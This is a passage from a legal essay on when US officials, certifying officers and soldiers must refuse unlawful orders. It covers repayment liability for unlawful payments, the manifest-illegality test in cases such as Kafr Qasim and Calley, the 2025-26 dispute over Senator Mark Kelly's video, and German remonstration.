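The engineer would have to rely on a disclosure, and the violation must be "related to a Federal contract". The company could argue that this phrase means the rules on awarding and performing contracts, not the law on disability benefits. The engineer could answer that the unlawful code is what the agency is paying the company to deliver. The engineer's reading seems reasonable, but the engineer would be wise to allege an abuse of authority as well. Section 4712 defines this as an arbitrary use of authority that is inconsistent with the agency's mission or the contract's success, and denying people benefits they are legally owed is hard to reconcile with the mission of a benefits agency.

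The engineer may also never see the appointee's instruction. The agency would normally send a change request to the company, and a manager would turn it into a routine task, perhaps described only as a new address check. To make a protected disclosure, the engineer would first have to find out what the check was for and why the statute did not allow it.

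## Officials who must repay unlawful payments

The right to refuse helps an official only after an agency has retaliated. Federal payment law discourages officials from obeying an unlawful order in the first place. A certifying officer, who vouches that a payment is lawful, must personally repay it if it is not. To get the forbidden grant instalment paid, the appointee therefore needs both the grants official's cooperation and the signature of a certifying officer, who could end up owing the money.

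### How a payment leaves the government

Suppose the instalment is $50,000. The department took on an obligation, or a legal commitment to pay, when it awarded the grant. When the instalment falls due, staff prepare a voucher, a payment request with supporting records. The certifying officer checks and signs it. A disbursing officer, who in most civilian cases works for the Treasury, then releases the money.

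| Step | Who can stop the payment | How | Liability for an unlawful payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | The official who signs the award | By not signing | None in most agencies |
| Voucher | The staff who prepare and approve it | By withholding approval | None in most agencies |
| Certification | The certifying officer | By questioning the voucher or refusing to certify it | Must repay |
| Disbursement | The disbursing officer | By rejecting a voucher that lacks certification, has the wrong form or contains a wrong sum | Only for failing to check form and certification |

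The Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority to Recover Travel Payments Made in Violation of Federal Regulations* (2020) explains that the disbursing officer does not have to ask whether the payment complies with other laws. The 2025 dispute over DOGE's access to the Treasury's payment systems concerned disbursement, which takes place after the agencies' own officers have certified the payments.

If the certifying officer refuses, the head of the department can certify the voucher personally or authorise someone else in writing to do it. As with other refusals, the payment may still go out, but whoever signs takes on the liability, so the appointee has to find someone willing to risk $50,000.

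Before 1912, the same official often prepared, examined and paid a voucher. Disbursing officers built large and expensive auditing staffs to protect themselves, according to a memorandum by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Congress then gave the checking to other officials, and each group began to rely on the other. Disbursing officers thought they could trust the certificate, while many certifying officers regarded it as a formality (GAO, 1990). A 1933 executive order added to the confusion by moving most disbursement to the Treasury and making certifying officers accountable. GAO proposed the 1941 Act that divided the duties as they stand today, because it wanted "the closest possible relationship between liability and fault".

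### What the certifying officer answers for

Section 3528 of title 31, printed in the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials*, makes the certifying officer responsible for the facts in the voucher and its records, for the calculations, and for the legality of the payment under the appropriation. The officer must repay a payment if:

- it was illegal, improper or incorrect because the certificate was inaccurate or misleading;
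- the law prohibited it;
- it was not a legal obligation under the appropriation.

An officer becomes liable as soon as the money is paid out, even if the officer was not careless. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006), the standard manual on the subject, states that a superior's instruction to pay is no defence, and neither is pressure of other work. The government can seek repayment from the officer before seeking it from the recipient, although any money it recovers from the recipient normally reduces the officer's debt.

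The appointee who gave the order owes nothing under section 3528. The 2020 opinion arose from an audit of travel by Thomas Price, a former Secretary of Health and Human Services. The department's inspector general found that the department had spent $392,787 in breach of federal regulations, mostly on charter flights. Price voluntarily repaid $51,887. The Office of Legal Counsel advised that officials who certify unlawful travel payments are liable even though they gain nothing, but an employee who benefits from a flight is liable only if a statute specifically allows it. The office admitted that these conclusions "are not intuitive". Congress has let the Defense Department extend liability to other civilian employees, but most agencies lack this power.

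This arrangement is practical because almost every civilian payment needs a certificate, so there is one identifiable person to hold responsible, and that person can always refuse to certify. But only the subordinate owes the money, which seems unfair when the superior knew the payment was unlawful and the subordinate only suspected it.

The Office of Legal Counsel also concluded that a payment "prohibited by law" includes one that a binding regulation prohibits. On that reading, a certifying officer in Rainey's time who obeyed a superior's order to make a payment in breach of the Federal Acquisition Regulation could have had to repay the money, but would have had no protection under section 2302 for refusing.

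The two statutes have complemented each other quite well since the 2017 amendment. Unlike Standley, a certifying officer is personally responsible for obeying the law in question, so an order to certify an unlawful payment plainly requires the officer to break that law.

### When the officer can escape the debt

Section 3528 allows relief from liability for a mistake of fact if the officer proves that the certificate was based on official records and that reasonable inquiry would not have revealed the truth. It also allows relief for an officer who acted in good faith, but only if no law specifically prohibited the payment and the government received value for it. Relief is discretionary, and the agency's failure to pursue the recipient can be a reason to deny it. Still, when GAO wrote its manual, it had found no case in which an officer who met either test was denied relief.

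When GAO decides whether to grant relief for a mistake of fact, it considers the conditions in which the official was working. In 1993, violence in Central Africa forced staff of the American embassy in Kinshasa to move to Brazzaville. An airline apparently threatened to stop carrying embassy personnel unless it was paid for evacuating their pets two years earlier. A certifying officer approved the payment based on information the Kinshasa staff gave by telephone. GAO relieved the officer of liability because insisting on more documents in an emergency would have been unreasonable.

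An officer is not excused, however, because the agency withheld information. In a 1970 decision, GAO considered an agency that would not tell its certifying officer what certain confidential expenses were for. Some statutes allow secret spending of this kind, but the agency had no such authority, so the officer would have been liable for signing. GAO's manual summarizes the rejected excuse as "I don't know and they wouldn't tell me". Officers therefore have a good reason to refuse to sign when a superior says they do not need to know what a payment is for.

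A certifying officer who pays the named grant programme probably cannot use either ground for relief, because the spending law specifically prohibits the payment and the officer can hardly claim to have missed facts that appear on the voucher. The outcome is less clear for the grantee with mixed activities. If the records concealed the activity that Congress had barred, the officer might qualify for relief because of a mistake of fact. An officer who knew about the activity but misread the law could not rely on good faith if the law specifically barred the payment. A certifying officer who obeys an order may therefore have to be right about the law, as may an employee who refuses one.

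### Jeffrey Elmore's $402.81

Jeffrey Elmore certified government purchase card payments for a Defense Department logistics centre in Ohio. Auditors found that four of the payments, worth $402.81 in total, were improper. His director asked GAO to relieve him of liability, but in *Mr. Jeffrey Elmore* (2007) GAO refused relief for all four.

Two payments, totalling $360, were for restaurant lunches for 16 contractors and 7 employees. Local guidance prohibited using the cards for food. The centre claimed that Elmore had obtained oral approval from a government lawyer, but the lawyer's office denied this and said it had previously advised against similar lunches.

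A third payment, of $22.81, was for disposable coffee cups for visitors. Auditors had already held Elmore liable for similar purchases he certified in 2001 and 2002. The Defense Department's finance service relieved him of that debt in March 2004, for reasons the centre could not explain. The new purchase was in July 2004, so GAO concluded that he knew or should have known the payment was improper.

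The last payment was a $20 late fee for a university course. The employee who had incurred it retired and left her successor a note saying a fee might appear. The successor approved the charge, and Elmore certified it without a supporting document. The university later found it should not have charged the fee, but it would not return the money. GAO thought the words "late fee" should have prompted a question, since a late fee suggests somebody was at fault.

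GAO decided each item on good faith, so it did not consider whether a law specifically prohibited the payments or whether the government had received value. It asked whether the officer had doubts, or reasonably should have had them, and what he did about them. Oral advice that nobody can prove is of little use under this test, so an officer who asks a lawyer about a doubtful payment should get the answer in writing.

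The decision also helps officers who want to refuse. The agency's rules told officials like Elmore not to dispute improper purchases if the bank that issued the card was entitled to payment. GAO would not read those rules as overriding section 3528, because an officer who is liable for a payment must be able to question it. The grants official's department could not use a similar instruction to stop its certifying officer from refusing.

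### Payments too large to repay

Most officials could find $402.81. Few could repay $50,000 without hardship, and nobody on a government salary could repay a $40 million grant.

An officer's expected cost is roughly the chance that the government collects, multiplied by the payment or the most the officer could pay, whichever is smaller. The deterrent therefore stops growing once the payment exceeds what the officer could pay. If the officer could raise $150,000 and the chance of collection is 10 per cent, the expected cost is about $40 for Elmore's purchases, $5,000 for the $50,000 instalment and $15,000 for the $40 million grant. The grant is 800 times as large as the instalment, but its expected cost is only three times as high.

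GAO faced this problem in the case of a Transportation Department employee who stole more than $850,000 in 1977 by adding his own name to six vouchers for public transport grants. His purchases of luxury cars and a topless bar in Washington led to his discovery. Each voucher listed about ten payees. If his name was on the list when the certifying officer signed, the officer should have noticed one individual among the transit agencies. If the employee added it afterwards, the individual sums could not have matched the total when the officer signed, and the officer should have checked the addition.

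GAO told the department to collect the full loss from the certifying officer, minus whatever it recovered from the thief and his property. GAO accepts in its manual that nobody expects an officer to repay several hundred thousand dollars, but argues that having to repay even part of such a loss sends an important message and that the deterrent effect is "certain if indeterminable".

That seems plausible for carelessness, because an officer can avoid the risk by checking the voucher. It is less clear for an officer whose superior threatens dismissal, because refusing could cost that officer a salary immediately, while the debt may never fall due. But the government has effective ways to collect. It can withhold the officer's pay until the debt is settled, and the U.S. Code still provides for a marshal to seize and sell an official's property.

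The Treasury Department's *Certifying Officer Training* says that the government must settle certifying officers' accounts within three years, after which it may be unable to collect from them. A payment certified in December 2026 would stay open to review until about December 2029, almost a year into the next presidential term, so an officer who certifies an unlawful payment on this administration's orders may have to repay it under the next.

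### Whose advice protects the officer

Under section 3529, a certifying officer, a disbursing officer or the head of an agency may ask the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, in advance whether a payment is lawful. The Comptroller General must generally answer, although a 1996 amendment sends some questions to the Office of Management and Budget or another agency. The answer is called an advance decision.

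GAO regards following an advance decision as an officer's only complete protection when the law is in doubt. *Responsibilities and Liabilities of Certifying Officers* (GAO, 1975) said that the opinion of an agency's general counsel, its chief lawyer, does not bind the officer, and treated a request for an advance decision as a test of good faith. GAO later accepted that consulting the agency's lawyers is evidence of good faith, but maintained that their advice does not guarantee protection.

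The Justice Department rejects this system. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Comptroller General's Authority to Relieve Disbursing and Certifying Officials From Liability* (1991) concludes that GAO cannot constitutionally relieve executive officials of liability. It relies first on *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), in which the Supreme Court held that the Comptroller General may not exercise executive power because Congress can remove him. The Court had treated interpreting and applying a statute as executive work, and GAO must do both to decide whether a payment complies with a statute. The Office also argued that relief by GAO would take away the executive's discretion over whether to sue and weaken the President's supervision of his officials.

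The objection to GAO's power over lawsuits is fairly strong after *Bowsher*. If GAO could cancel the debt, the Justice Department would lose its claim because an agent of Congress disagreed with it about the law. A defender of section 3528 could reply that Congress created the debt and may decide when it ends. But that argument equally supports relief by an executive official or a court, so it does not show that GAO must have the power.

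To replace GAO's protection, the Office of Legal Counsel recommended a Justice Department order stating that the department would not sue an official who had obtained an opinion from the general counsel that the payment was lawful. The order concerned the Justice Department's own staff, but the Treasury Department now presents the policy as applying to certifying officers in general. Treasury tells them that GAO no longer grants relief and that they should take legal questions to their own general counsel.

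GAO did not concede the point, and it decided Elmore's case 16 years after the 1991 opinion without discussing the constitutional objection. The Office of Legal Counsel went further in 2020, advising that each agency must decide for itself whether it has a valid claim against a certifying officer. The agency may then use the grounds for relief in section 3528 as a guide in deciding whether to collect.

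A certifying officer in an executive agency should therefore get a written opinion from the agency's general counsel before signing. The Justice Department's policy matters more than GAO's if the government later sues to recover the money, because the department conducts those lawsuits. The protection is only a policy, so a later administration could change it.

It also weakens the reason for making officers liable, which is to give them a financial interest in refusing unlawful payments. GAO works for Congress, while a general counsel works for the agency that wants to make the payment. If the appointee persuades the general counsel to approve the forbidden instalment, the certifying officer can sign with little fear of having to repay it.

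The opinion does not make the payment lawful, and an officer who thinks the opinion is plainly wrong can still refuse to pay. It may then be worthwhile to ask GAO, because an answer that the payment was unlawful would be useful evidence in a retaliation claim, even though the executive branch would not treat it as binding.

### The Antideficiency Act

The Antideficiency Act covers whoever authorises overspending, as well as certifying officers, so it can apply to the appointee whom section 3528 does not cover. It also forbids officials to commit money before Congress has provided it. They may not accept voluntary services, except in emergencies involving human life or property. They also may not exceed an apportionment, which is the share of an appropriation released for a particular period or purpose.

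According to GAO, the Antideficiency Act is the only one of the main spending statutes with both civil and criminal penalties. An agency can suspend offenders without pay or dismiss them. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully breaks the Act can be fined up to $5,000, imprisoned for up to two years, or both. But prosecutions have been extremely rare, if there have been any. The Justice Department would have to bring the charge, and it is unlikely to prosecute an appointee for carrying out the policy of the administration they both serve.

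The Act's criminal penalties therefore probably deter less than its wording suggests. The Act may be most useful to the grants official as a reason to refuse, since the official can cite a specific statute that makes the payment a potential crime.

GAO does not count the Act as a law that "specifically prohibited" a payment, because the Act limits spending in general and does not ban particular items. A certifying officer who accidentally overspends an appropriation in good faith could therefore still qualify for relief, unlike one who pays a programme that a law bars by name.

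### When computers began to calculate payments

These rules assume that someone reads the voucher. By the 1970s, a certifying officer might instead receive a payroll total of millions of dollars and the computer tapes supporting it. The officer could not check each payment, and trying would have cost far too much. GAO addressed the problem in a 1977 report, *New Methods Needed for Checking Payments Made by Computers*, which its manual summarises.

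GAO kept certifying officers liable but changed what they had to show to obtain relief. They would now rely on evidence about the system as a whole to show that payments were accurate and legal. Agencies should review the system at least once a year, check major changes between reviews, and give certifying officers information showing that it worked properly. If a payment later proved unlawful, GAO would consider whether the officer had evidence at the time that the system was reliable.

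In effect, the officer now certifies that it is reasonable to trust the payment system. In 1994 GAO relieved an officer at the National Science Foundation who had paid the wrong contractor because someone had entered an incorrect code. The officer had so many payments to process that examining the records behind each one would have been an undue burden. But an officer who knows that a particular payment is too high cannot use a computer error as an excuse, because the law does not authorize known overpayments.

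Agencies can also examine a random sample of vouchers. GAO ruled in 1963 that an officer who relied on sampling would still be liable for errors in the unexamined vouchers. Congress changed this the next year for vouchers of up to $100, and later let GAO set the limit, which was $2,500 when GAO wrote the manual. An officer who follows an approved sampling procedure in good faith is not liable for errors in vouchers outside the sample.

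Sampling is much more likely to find a repeated error than a single one. If an agency examines 5 per cent of its vouchers at random, a single unlawful voucher has a 95 per cent chance of not being examined. If an unlawful rule in the software affects 100 vouchers, the chance that none of them is examined is only about 0.6 per cent. The examiner must still recognise that the rule is unlawful, because a payment can match the software's instructions perfectly and break the law.

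Suppose the appointee has the department's software changed so that it pays the forbidden programme automatically. A proper check of the change should reveal the new rule, and the certifying officer would then have to refuse or risk liability. If the check does not reveal the rule, the officer could probably obtain relief for a mistake of fact. Section 3528 would not make anyone else liable for the money, including the appointee and the engineer who wrote the code. Certifying officers therefore have a good reason to demand evidence about the system, but little reason to look for problems that a satisfactory review did not find.

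In the 1980s GAO accepted that a certifying officer could sign vouchers electronically if the signature was unique, under the officer's sole control, and verifiable by the disbursing officer. An agency would struggle to meet these conditions if its software signed vouchers without the officer's involvement.

Recent changes do not appear to have shifted liability away from certifying officers. An executive order of March 2025 directed the Treasury to screen more payments before they go out, but an executive order cannot amend section 3528. The text that the Government Publishing Office authenticated in February 2026 lists no amendment since 1998 and still makes the certifying officer responsible for a payment's legality.

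Section 3528 does not help when software unlawfully withholds money. If an agency's program stops disability payments to people who have moved twice in a year, there is no payment that an officer could have to repay. The statute gives certifying officers a reason to stop improper payments, and if anything encourages them to withhold a doubtful payment that someone is legally owed.

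## The soldier's duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order

Soldiers face a harder decision than civil servants about whether to obey an order. A certifying officer who obeys an unlawful order may owe the government money, but a soldier who does so may go to prison for murder. Soldiers may also be imprisoned for refusing a lawful order, and they often have only seconds to decide.

### What American military law punishes

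The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code of the American armed forces, punishes disobedience of lawful orders only. Article 90 covers wilful disobedience of "a lawful command" from a superior commissioned officer, and Article 92 covers failure to obey lawful regulations and other lawful orders. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025) lists the maximum penalties. Wilful disobedience of a superior officer carries up to five years' confinement and a dishonourable discharge, or death in time of war. The maximum confinement is two years for breaking a general order and six months for disobeying most other orders.

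Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, an executive order that supplements the Code, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate disobeys it "at the subordinate's peril". The inference does not extend to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. The military judge, not the panel of service members that acts as the jury, decides whether the order was lawful. A soldier's conscience, religion or personal philosophy does not excuse disobedience of a lawful order.

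An order is also unlawful if it does not relate to military duty or if the officer lacks the authority to give it. For example, a private who refuses a captain's order to repair the captain's own car for purely personal reasons cannot be punished under Article 90. Military courts have also accepted a defence where an order contradicted a service regulation, or where a soldier could not obey two conflicting orders at once.

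Articles 90 and 92 of the Code do not punish a soldier for refusing an illegal order, but they do not require refusal. The duty to refuse comes mostly from the crime the soldier would commit by obeying. Killing a prisoner, for example, is murder even if an officer ordered it. Human Rights First, an advocacy group, therefore goes a little too far when it writes that the Code "equally demands disobedience when the order given is illegal".

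The Defense Department's Law of War Manual also states the duty to disobey directly, but only for orders to violate the law of war that are clearly illegal or that the subordinate knows to be illegal. Its examples are orders to fire on shipwrecked people and to kill defenceless captives. Subordinates do not have to screen their orders for questionable points of law, and the duty applies less when they are not competent to judge whether a rule has been broken.

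### The four outcomes

Rule 916(d) of the Manual for Courts-Martial gives soldiers who obeyed an unlawful order a defence to any offence. They lose it if they knew the order was unlawful, or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

| | The soldier obeys | The soldier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful order | No offence, because the order justifies the act | A crime under Article 90 or 92 |
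| Unlawful order | Excused, unless the soldier knew or an ordinary person would have known | No crime of disobedience, but the soldier may have to wait for a judge to confirm it |

A lawful order justifies a soldier's act whatever the soldier believed about the order, whereas an unlawful order can only excuse the soldier, depending on what the soldier believed. *United States v. Smith* (2010) concerned an Army dog handler charged with maltreating detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. The trial judge told the panel that any order to use dogs to aid interrogations would have been unlawful. On appeal, the handler argued that the judge should also have explained the defence of obeying a lawful order. The appeals court pointed out that this defence, unlike the one in Rule 916(d), does not depend on what the accused reasonably believed. Once the judge had ruled the order unlawful, the handler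 could argue only that he should be excused for obeying it.

War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argues that Rule 916(d) resolves the tension between obedience and legality, since soldiers in combat cannot make fine legal distinctions. But the rule resolves it only for soldiers who obey, because it does not excuse a soldier who refuses a lawful order because of a reasonable mistake about the law.

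A soldier who refuses an order that seems as likely to be lawful as unlawful has roughly an even chance of having committed a crime. Obeying it carries very little legal risk, because an order that leaves a careful person undecided is not one that an ordinary person would know to be illegal. A soldier who cares only about staying out of prison will therefore obey in nearly every doubtful case. This seems to be the intended result, even though it means that soldiers will carry out some unlawful orders.

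### Nuremberg and earlier law

American law once did not excuse subordinates for following unlawful orders. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held a Navy captain absolutely liable for unlawfully seizing a foreign ship, even though he had followed instructions from the executive that went further than the statute allowed (Insco, 2003).

A German court used something close to the modern test in 1921. Two officers had helped fire on lifeboats after their submarine sank the hospital ship *Llandovery Castle*. The court sentenced each to four years in prison because everyone knew that killing people in lifeboats was illegal.

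The Allies applied a stricter rule to the German leaders after the Second World War. Under Article 8 of the Nuremberg Charter, orders from a government or superior could reduce a defendant's sentence but could not free him from responsibility. The International Military Tribunal added in its 1946 judgment that the true test was whether "moral choice was in fact possible". It found nothing to mitigate the crimes of Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the armed forces' high command, and sentenced him to death.

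Article 8 of the Nuremberg Charter does not mention manifest illegality, although Nuremberg is often given as the origin of the duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders. Its rule had no exceptions, which was easy to defend when the defendant was a field marshal who had helped write the orders. The same rule would be much harsher on a conscript who could not have known an order was unlawful, and later courts had to try defendants of lower rank.

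### Kafr Qasim

On 29 October 1956, the day Israel invaded the Sinai peninsula, its army brought forward the curfew on several Arab villages inside Israel. The headman of Kafr Qasim learned of this about half an hour before the five o'clock curfew. He warned a sergeant that hundreds of villagers were at work elsewhere and could not know about the change. Major Shmuel Malinki of the Border Police had ordered his men to shoot anyone found outdoors, including people coming home from work. Lieutenant Gabriel Dahan's platoon stopped the returning villagers at the edge of Kafr Qasim and killed nearly fifty people, many of them women and children. Most platoons in the neighbouring villages had the same order but let latecomers go home.

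A military court under Judge Benjamin Halevy convicted eight of the eleven defendants in October 1958. Israeli law excused obedience to a superior unless the order was manifestly unlawful, so the court had to define that term. It held that the illegality must be as visible as a black flag flying over the order, "piercing the eye and revolting the heart". A formal defect, or one that only a lawyer could find, was not enough. The order to shoot returning workers met this test.

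Malinki was sentenced to 17 years in prison and Dahan to 15. An appeal court, the chief of staff and the president all reduced the sentences, and everyone convicted was free by 1960. A separate court acquitted the brigade commander, Colonel Issachar Shadmi, of murder and fined him a token sum for exceeding his authority over the curfew.

The black flag test relies on soldiers recognising a terrible order. The conduct of the other platoons is good evidence that they could. But Dahan's men had the same training and heard the same order, and their conduct shows that many soldiers will not recognise such an order, or will obey it anyway.

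### Calley

Lieutenant William Calley led a platoon into the Vietnamese village of My Lai on 16 March 1968. The soldiers met no resistance. They rounded up villagers, and Calley ordered his men to shoot them and fired on them himself. At his court-martial he claimed that his company commander, Captain Ernest Medina, had ordered the company to kill everyone in the village. Medina denied it, and another court-martial later acquitted him.

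The judge instructed the panel that an order to kill unresisting people in American custody would be illegal. If the panel found that Calley had received such an order, it had to decide whether he knew it was illegal and, if not, whether a man of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. In March 1971 the panel convicted him of murdering at least 22 people and sentenced him to life imprisonment with hard labour.

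Calley's lawyers argued on appeal that this test was unfair to soldiers of below-average intelligence. They wanted the excuse of obeying orders to fail only if a person of "the commonest understanding" would have seen that the order was illegal. The Court of Military Appeals upheld the conviction in *United States v. Calley* (1973). Judge Robert Quinn thought the wording made no difference in Calley's case, since even the most ignorant soldier in Vietnam would have known that he could not kill these villagers. Judge William Darden dissented because he thought the ordinary-person standard was too demanding for an army that recruits people of widely varying intelligence and trains them to obey.

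Darden had a point about fairness, but his standard would also reward an army for recruiting badly and teaching its soldiers little. Rule 916(d) keeps the test of whether a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known the order was unlawful.

Calley's superiors reduced his sentence to 20 years and then to 10. He served about three and a half years, mostly confined to his quarters. As at Kafr Qasim, the courts set a firm rule and the authorities then reduced the punishment, which a soldier comparing the risks of obeying and refusing might reasonably notice.

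### The Rome Statute and the German Soldiers Act

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, is closer to the Kafr Qasim test than to Nuremberg. Under Article 33, a person who committed a crime under orders is excused only if they had a legal obligation to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The article treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence matters mainly for war crimes. The article also covers orders from civilian superiors, so a government official could rely on the defence or be denied it.

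Section 11 of the German Soldiers Act requires soldiers to carry out orders completely, conscientiously and at once. Ignoring an order is not disobedience if the order violates human dignity or serves no official purpose, and soldiers must not obey an order if doing so would be a criminal offence. A soldier who obeys a criminal order is guilty only if he recognised that he was committing a crime or if this was obvious from the circumstances he knew about.

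The German Act also excuses some soldiers who refuse an order because they wrongly believe that it violates human dignity or has no official purpose. A soldier is excused only if he could not have avoided the mistake and could not reasonably have been expected to use legal remedies instead. American law has not settled whether a comparable mistake excuses a civilian employee.

### Doubts about a whole deployment

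The "manifestly unlawful" test works best when a soldier is ordered to commit an immediate, visible crime, but it gives almost no help to a soldier who thinks the war or deployment itself is illegal.

Specialist Michael New was an Army medic in Germany whose unit was preparing to join a United Nations mission in Macedonia. In October 1995 he came to a formation without the UN cap and shoulder patch his commanders ordered the unit to wear. He argued that nobody had lawfully authorised the insignia and that the deployment was illegal because Congress had not approved it.

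According to Toomey in *United States v. New*, a decision of the Army's appeals court, the trial judge ruled that both the mission and the uniform changes were legal, so New could not offer the panel any evidence that they were not. His remaining defences were mistake, inability to comply and obedience to higher orders. One officer on the panel had given the same order to his own troops, and New later claimed this showed bias. The panel convicted him and sentenced him to a bad-conduct discharge. In 2001 the highest military court upheld the result and declined to review the legality of the deployment, which it considered a political question for the President and Congress.

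New would have struggled even before a sympathetic judge. Wearing a cap is not a crime, so the order did not require him personally to do anything the law forbids. Standley's civilian claim similarly failed partly because the duty he cited was not his own. The Nuremberg tribunals divided responsibility the same way, trying leaders for planning aggressive war but not the privates who fought it.

Courts have good reasons to treat the legality of a deployment as a political question. An army could hardly function if each soldier decided whether each deployment was legal, and voters can remove a President who starts an illegal war. But if courts do treat the question as political, a soldier can risk death in an unlawful war without ever getting a ruling on it.

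Domestic deployments raise the same problem. The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to use the Army or Air Force to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The Insurrection Act makes a broad exception when the President "considers" that unlawful obstructions or rebellion make ordinary enforcement impracticable. A private on a street corner cannot tell whether the exception applies, because it depends on the President's judgment about conditions across the state.

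A particular order within a deployment can be much easier to judge than the deployment itself. Under federal law, a military officer who brings troops to a polling place during an election can be imprisoned for up to five years, unless force is needed to repel armed enemies of the United States. A lieutenant told to post armed soldiers at a quiet polling station could recognise the problem without deciding whether the deployment was lawful.

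### The lawmakers' video

In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the armed forces or intelligence agencies, released a 90-second video for people serving in them. They told viewers "You can refuse illegal orders" and then "You must refuse illegal orders", but did not identify any. At the time, American officers and allied governments were questioning the legality of strikes on suspected drug boats, and courts were hearing challenges to National Guard deployments in several cities (Cole, 2026, *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth's bid to punish Mark Kelly*). President Trump accused the six of sedition "punishable by DEATH".

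The video stated American law correctly but incompletely. A service member may refuse any unlawful order without committing the crime of disobedience, but must refuse only those that are clearly illegal or that they know to be illegal. The speakers did not mention that courts infer that orders are lawful, or that someone who misjudges an order can go to prison. Haley Fuller, writing for Military.com, criticised them for giving no examples in an area where troops take personal risks.

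The Pentagon took action only against Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, a retired Navy captain and the only one of the six who had retired from the military. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees' Speech?* explains that the Pentagon can recall retirees to active duty and potentially discipline them under the Uniform Code. On 5 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured him and began proceedings that could lower his retired rank and pension. Hegseth accused him of calling lawful operations illegal and counselling troops to refuse lawful orders.

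Kelly sued a week later. In February a grand jury in Washington refused to indict the six lawmakers, and Judge Richard Leon barred the Pentagon from punishing Kelly while his lawsuit continued. Military Times' *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Kelly’s punishment for unlawful orders video* (2026) reports that Leon found that the Pentagon had violated Kelly's right to free speech and threatened the liberties of "millions of military retirees".

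The government's case rests mainly on *Parker v. Levy* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld the prison sentence of a serving officer who had publicly urged soldiers to refuse to deploy during the Vietnam War (Reason, 2026). The Court reasoned that the armed forces are a "specialized society" whose need for obedience justifies limits on speech that the Constitution would otherwise forbid. The Justice Department wants to extend this reasoning to retired officers, who keep their rank, draw military pay and remain subject to military law. In its appeal brief, quoted by News From The States, the department conceded that retirees may have more freedom to speak than serving officers in some respects, but denied that they have as much as civilians.

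The department also had to explain how a correct statement of law could undermine discipline. It argued that Kelly's later criticism of particular military decisions showed what he had meant, so Hegseth could infer that Kelly was encouraging troops to disobey lawful orders. According to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*, the department's lawyer told the appeals court that retired officers who want none of the obligations of membership "must give up the benefits".

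Kelly's side replies that *Parker* concerned an active-duty officer, and that a retired officer who is now a senator commands no troops. Just Security's *Lessons from the Pentagon’s Empty Case Against Mark Kelly* adds that nobody can incite disobedience of orders that have not been given. At the hearing on 7 May 2026, two of the three appeals judges seemed to agree with Kelly. One observed that the Naval Academy teaches its students what Kelly had said, Cole reports. The third, Judge Karen Henderson, appeared somewhat more sympathetic to the government.

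Kelly seems to have the better argument about the video, since it would be odd to punish a retired officer for repeating what the armed forces teach. The government's argument would be stronger if he had told troops to refuse a specific order that turned out to be lawful, which is much closer to what the officer in *Parker* did. *Parker* does not settle the status of retirees, so the appeals court could still allow some limits on what they may say.

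RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026) reports that the injunction protecting Kelly was still in force on 14 September 2026. The appeal was apparently still undecided, but its outcome would not change what Articles 90 and 92 punish.

### Reaching a lawyer in time

Few soldiers can judge a doubtful order alone, so the duty to disobey depends partly on whether they can get advice before they must act. An order normally requires immediate compliance unless it states or implies otherwise, and a soldier who refuses and makes no move to comply has already committed the offence. If the order is for a later date, announcing an intention to disobey is not yet disobedience. A soldier ordered on Monday to deploy on Friday can therefore object and consult a lawyer first, but one told to open fire has no time to do so.

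A soldier who doubts an order can ask a judge advocate, one of the armed forces' own lawyers, but many judge advocates advise the commander who gave the order. Military defence lawyers represent individual soldiers, but usually after the soldier is suspected of an offence. The Orders Project, founded in 2020, puts service members in touch with experienced outside lawyers. It belongs to the National Institute of Military Justice, which filed a brief supporting Kelly.

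Legal advice protects a soldier less well than it protects a certifying officer. A soldier who disobeys an order because a lawyer wrongly advised that it was illegal can still be convicted if the judge finds the order lawful. If the lawyer correctly advises that the order is illegal and the soldier obeys it, the advice is evidence that the soldier knew it was illegal, and that knowledge defeats the defence in Rule 916(d). Legal advice is probably most useful when it reaches the commander first and stops the order from being issued.

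That requires military lawyers who are willing to object. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want them to be roadblocks to the President's orders. Their successors have reason to fear dismissal if they object.

The Kelly case could also reduce the supply of outside legal advice. Philip Cave, an editor of the Orders Project, is a retired Navy judge advocate. Retired officers like him are among the few lawyers who know military law well and no longer answer to a commander. Some of them may keep quiet if the courts let the Pentagon cut a retired officer's pension for publicly telling troops that they may refuse illegal orders.

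## Germany and the European Union

German law tries to settle disputes over an order before anyone acts on it, through a procedure called remonstration, in which the official objects to superiors. If they uphold the order, the official usually has to obey but is no longer responsible for the result. The European Union has a similar procedure for its own staff. In the United States, by contrast, an employee who refuses an order may wait years to learn whether the refusal was justified.

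### Where the German rule comes from

After the Nazi period, many German officials claimed that they had only followed orders. Lawmakers responded by tightening the duty to object, according to *Remonstration*, an explainer in the left-wing daily taz. Officials became personally responsible for unlawful acts if they had not objected, and they had to refuse orders that were recognisably criminal or violated human dignity.

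The rule now appears in two statutes with almost the same wording. Section 63 of the Federal Civil Service Act covers federal officials. Section 36 of the Civil Servants Status Act covers officials of the states and municipalities, such as state police officers and many teachers. Both Acts apply only to *Beamte*, officials with a special status in public law, not to government staff on ordinary employment contracts.

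Until 2006, the federation could only set a framework, which each state had to follow in its own civil service law. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Regelung des Statusrechts der Beamtinnen und Beamten* (2007) explains that a constitutional amendment abolished that framework power. The federal government proposed the Status Act to replace the old framework law. State parliaments therefore cannot change or suspend the duty to object under section 36, according to taz.

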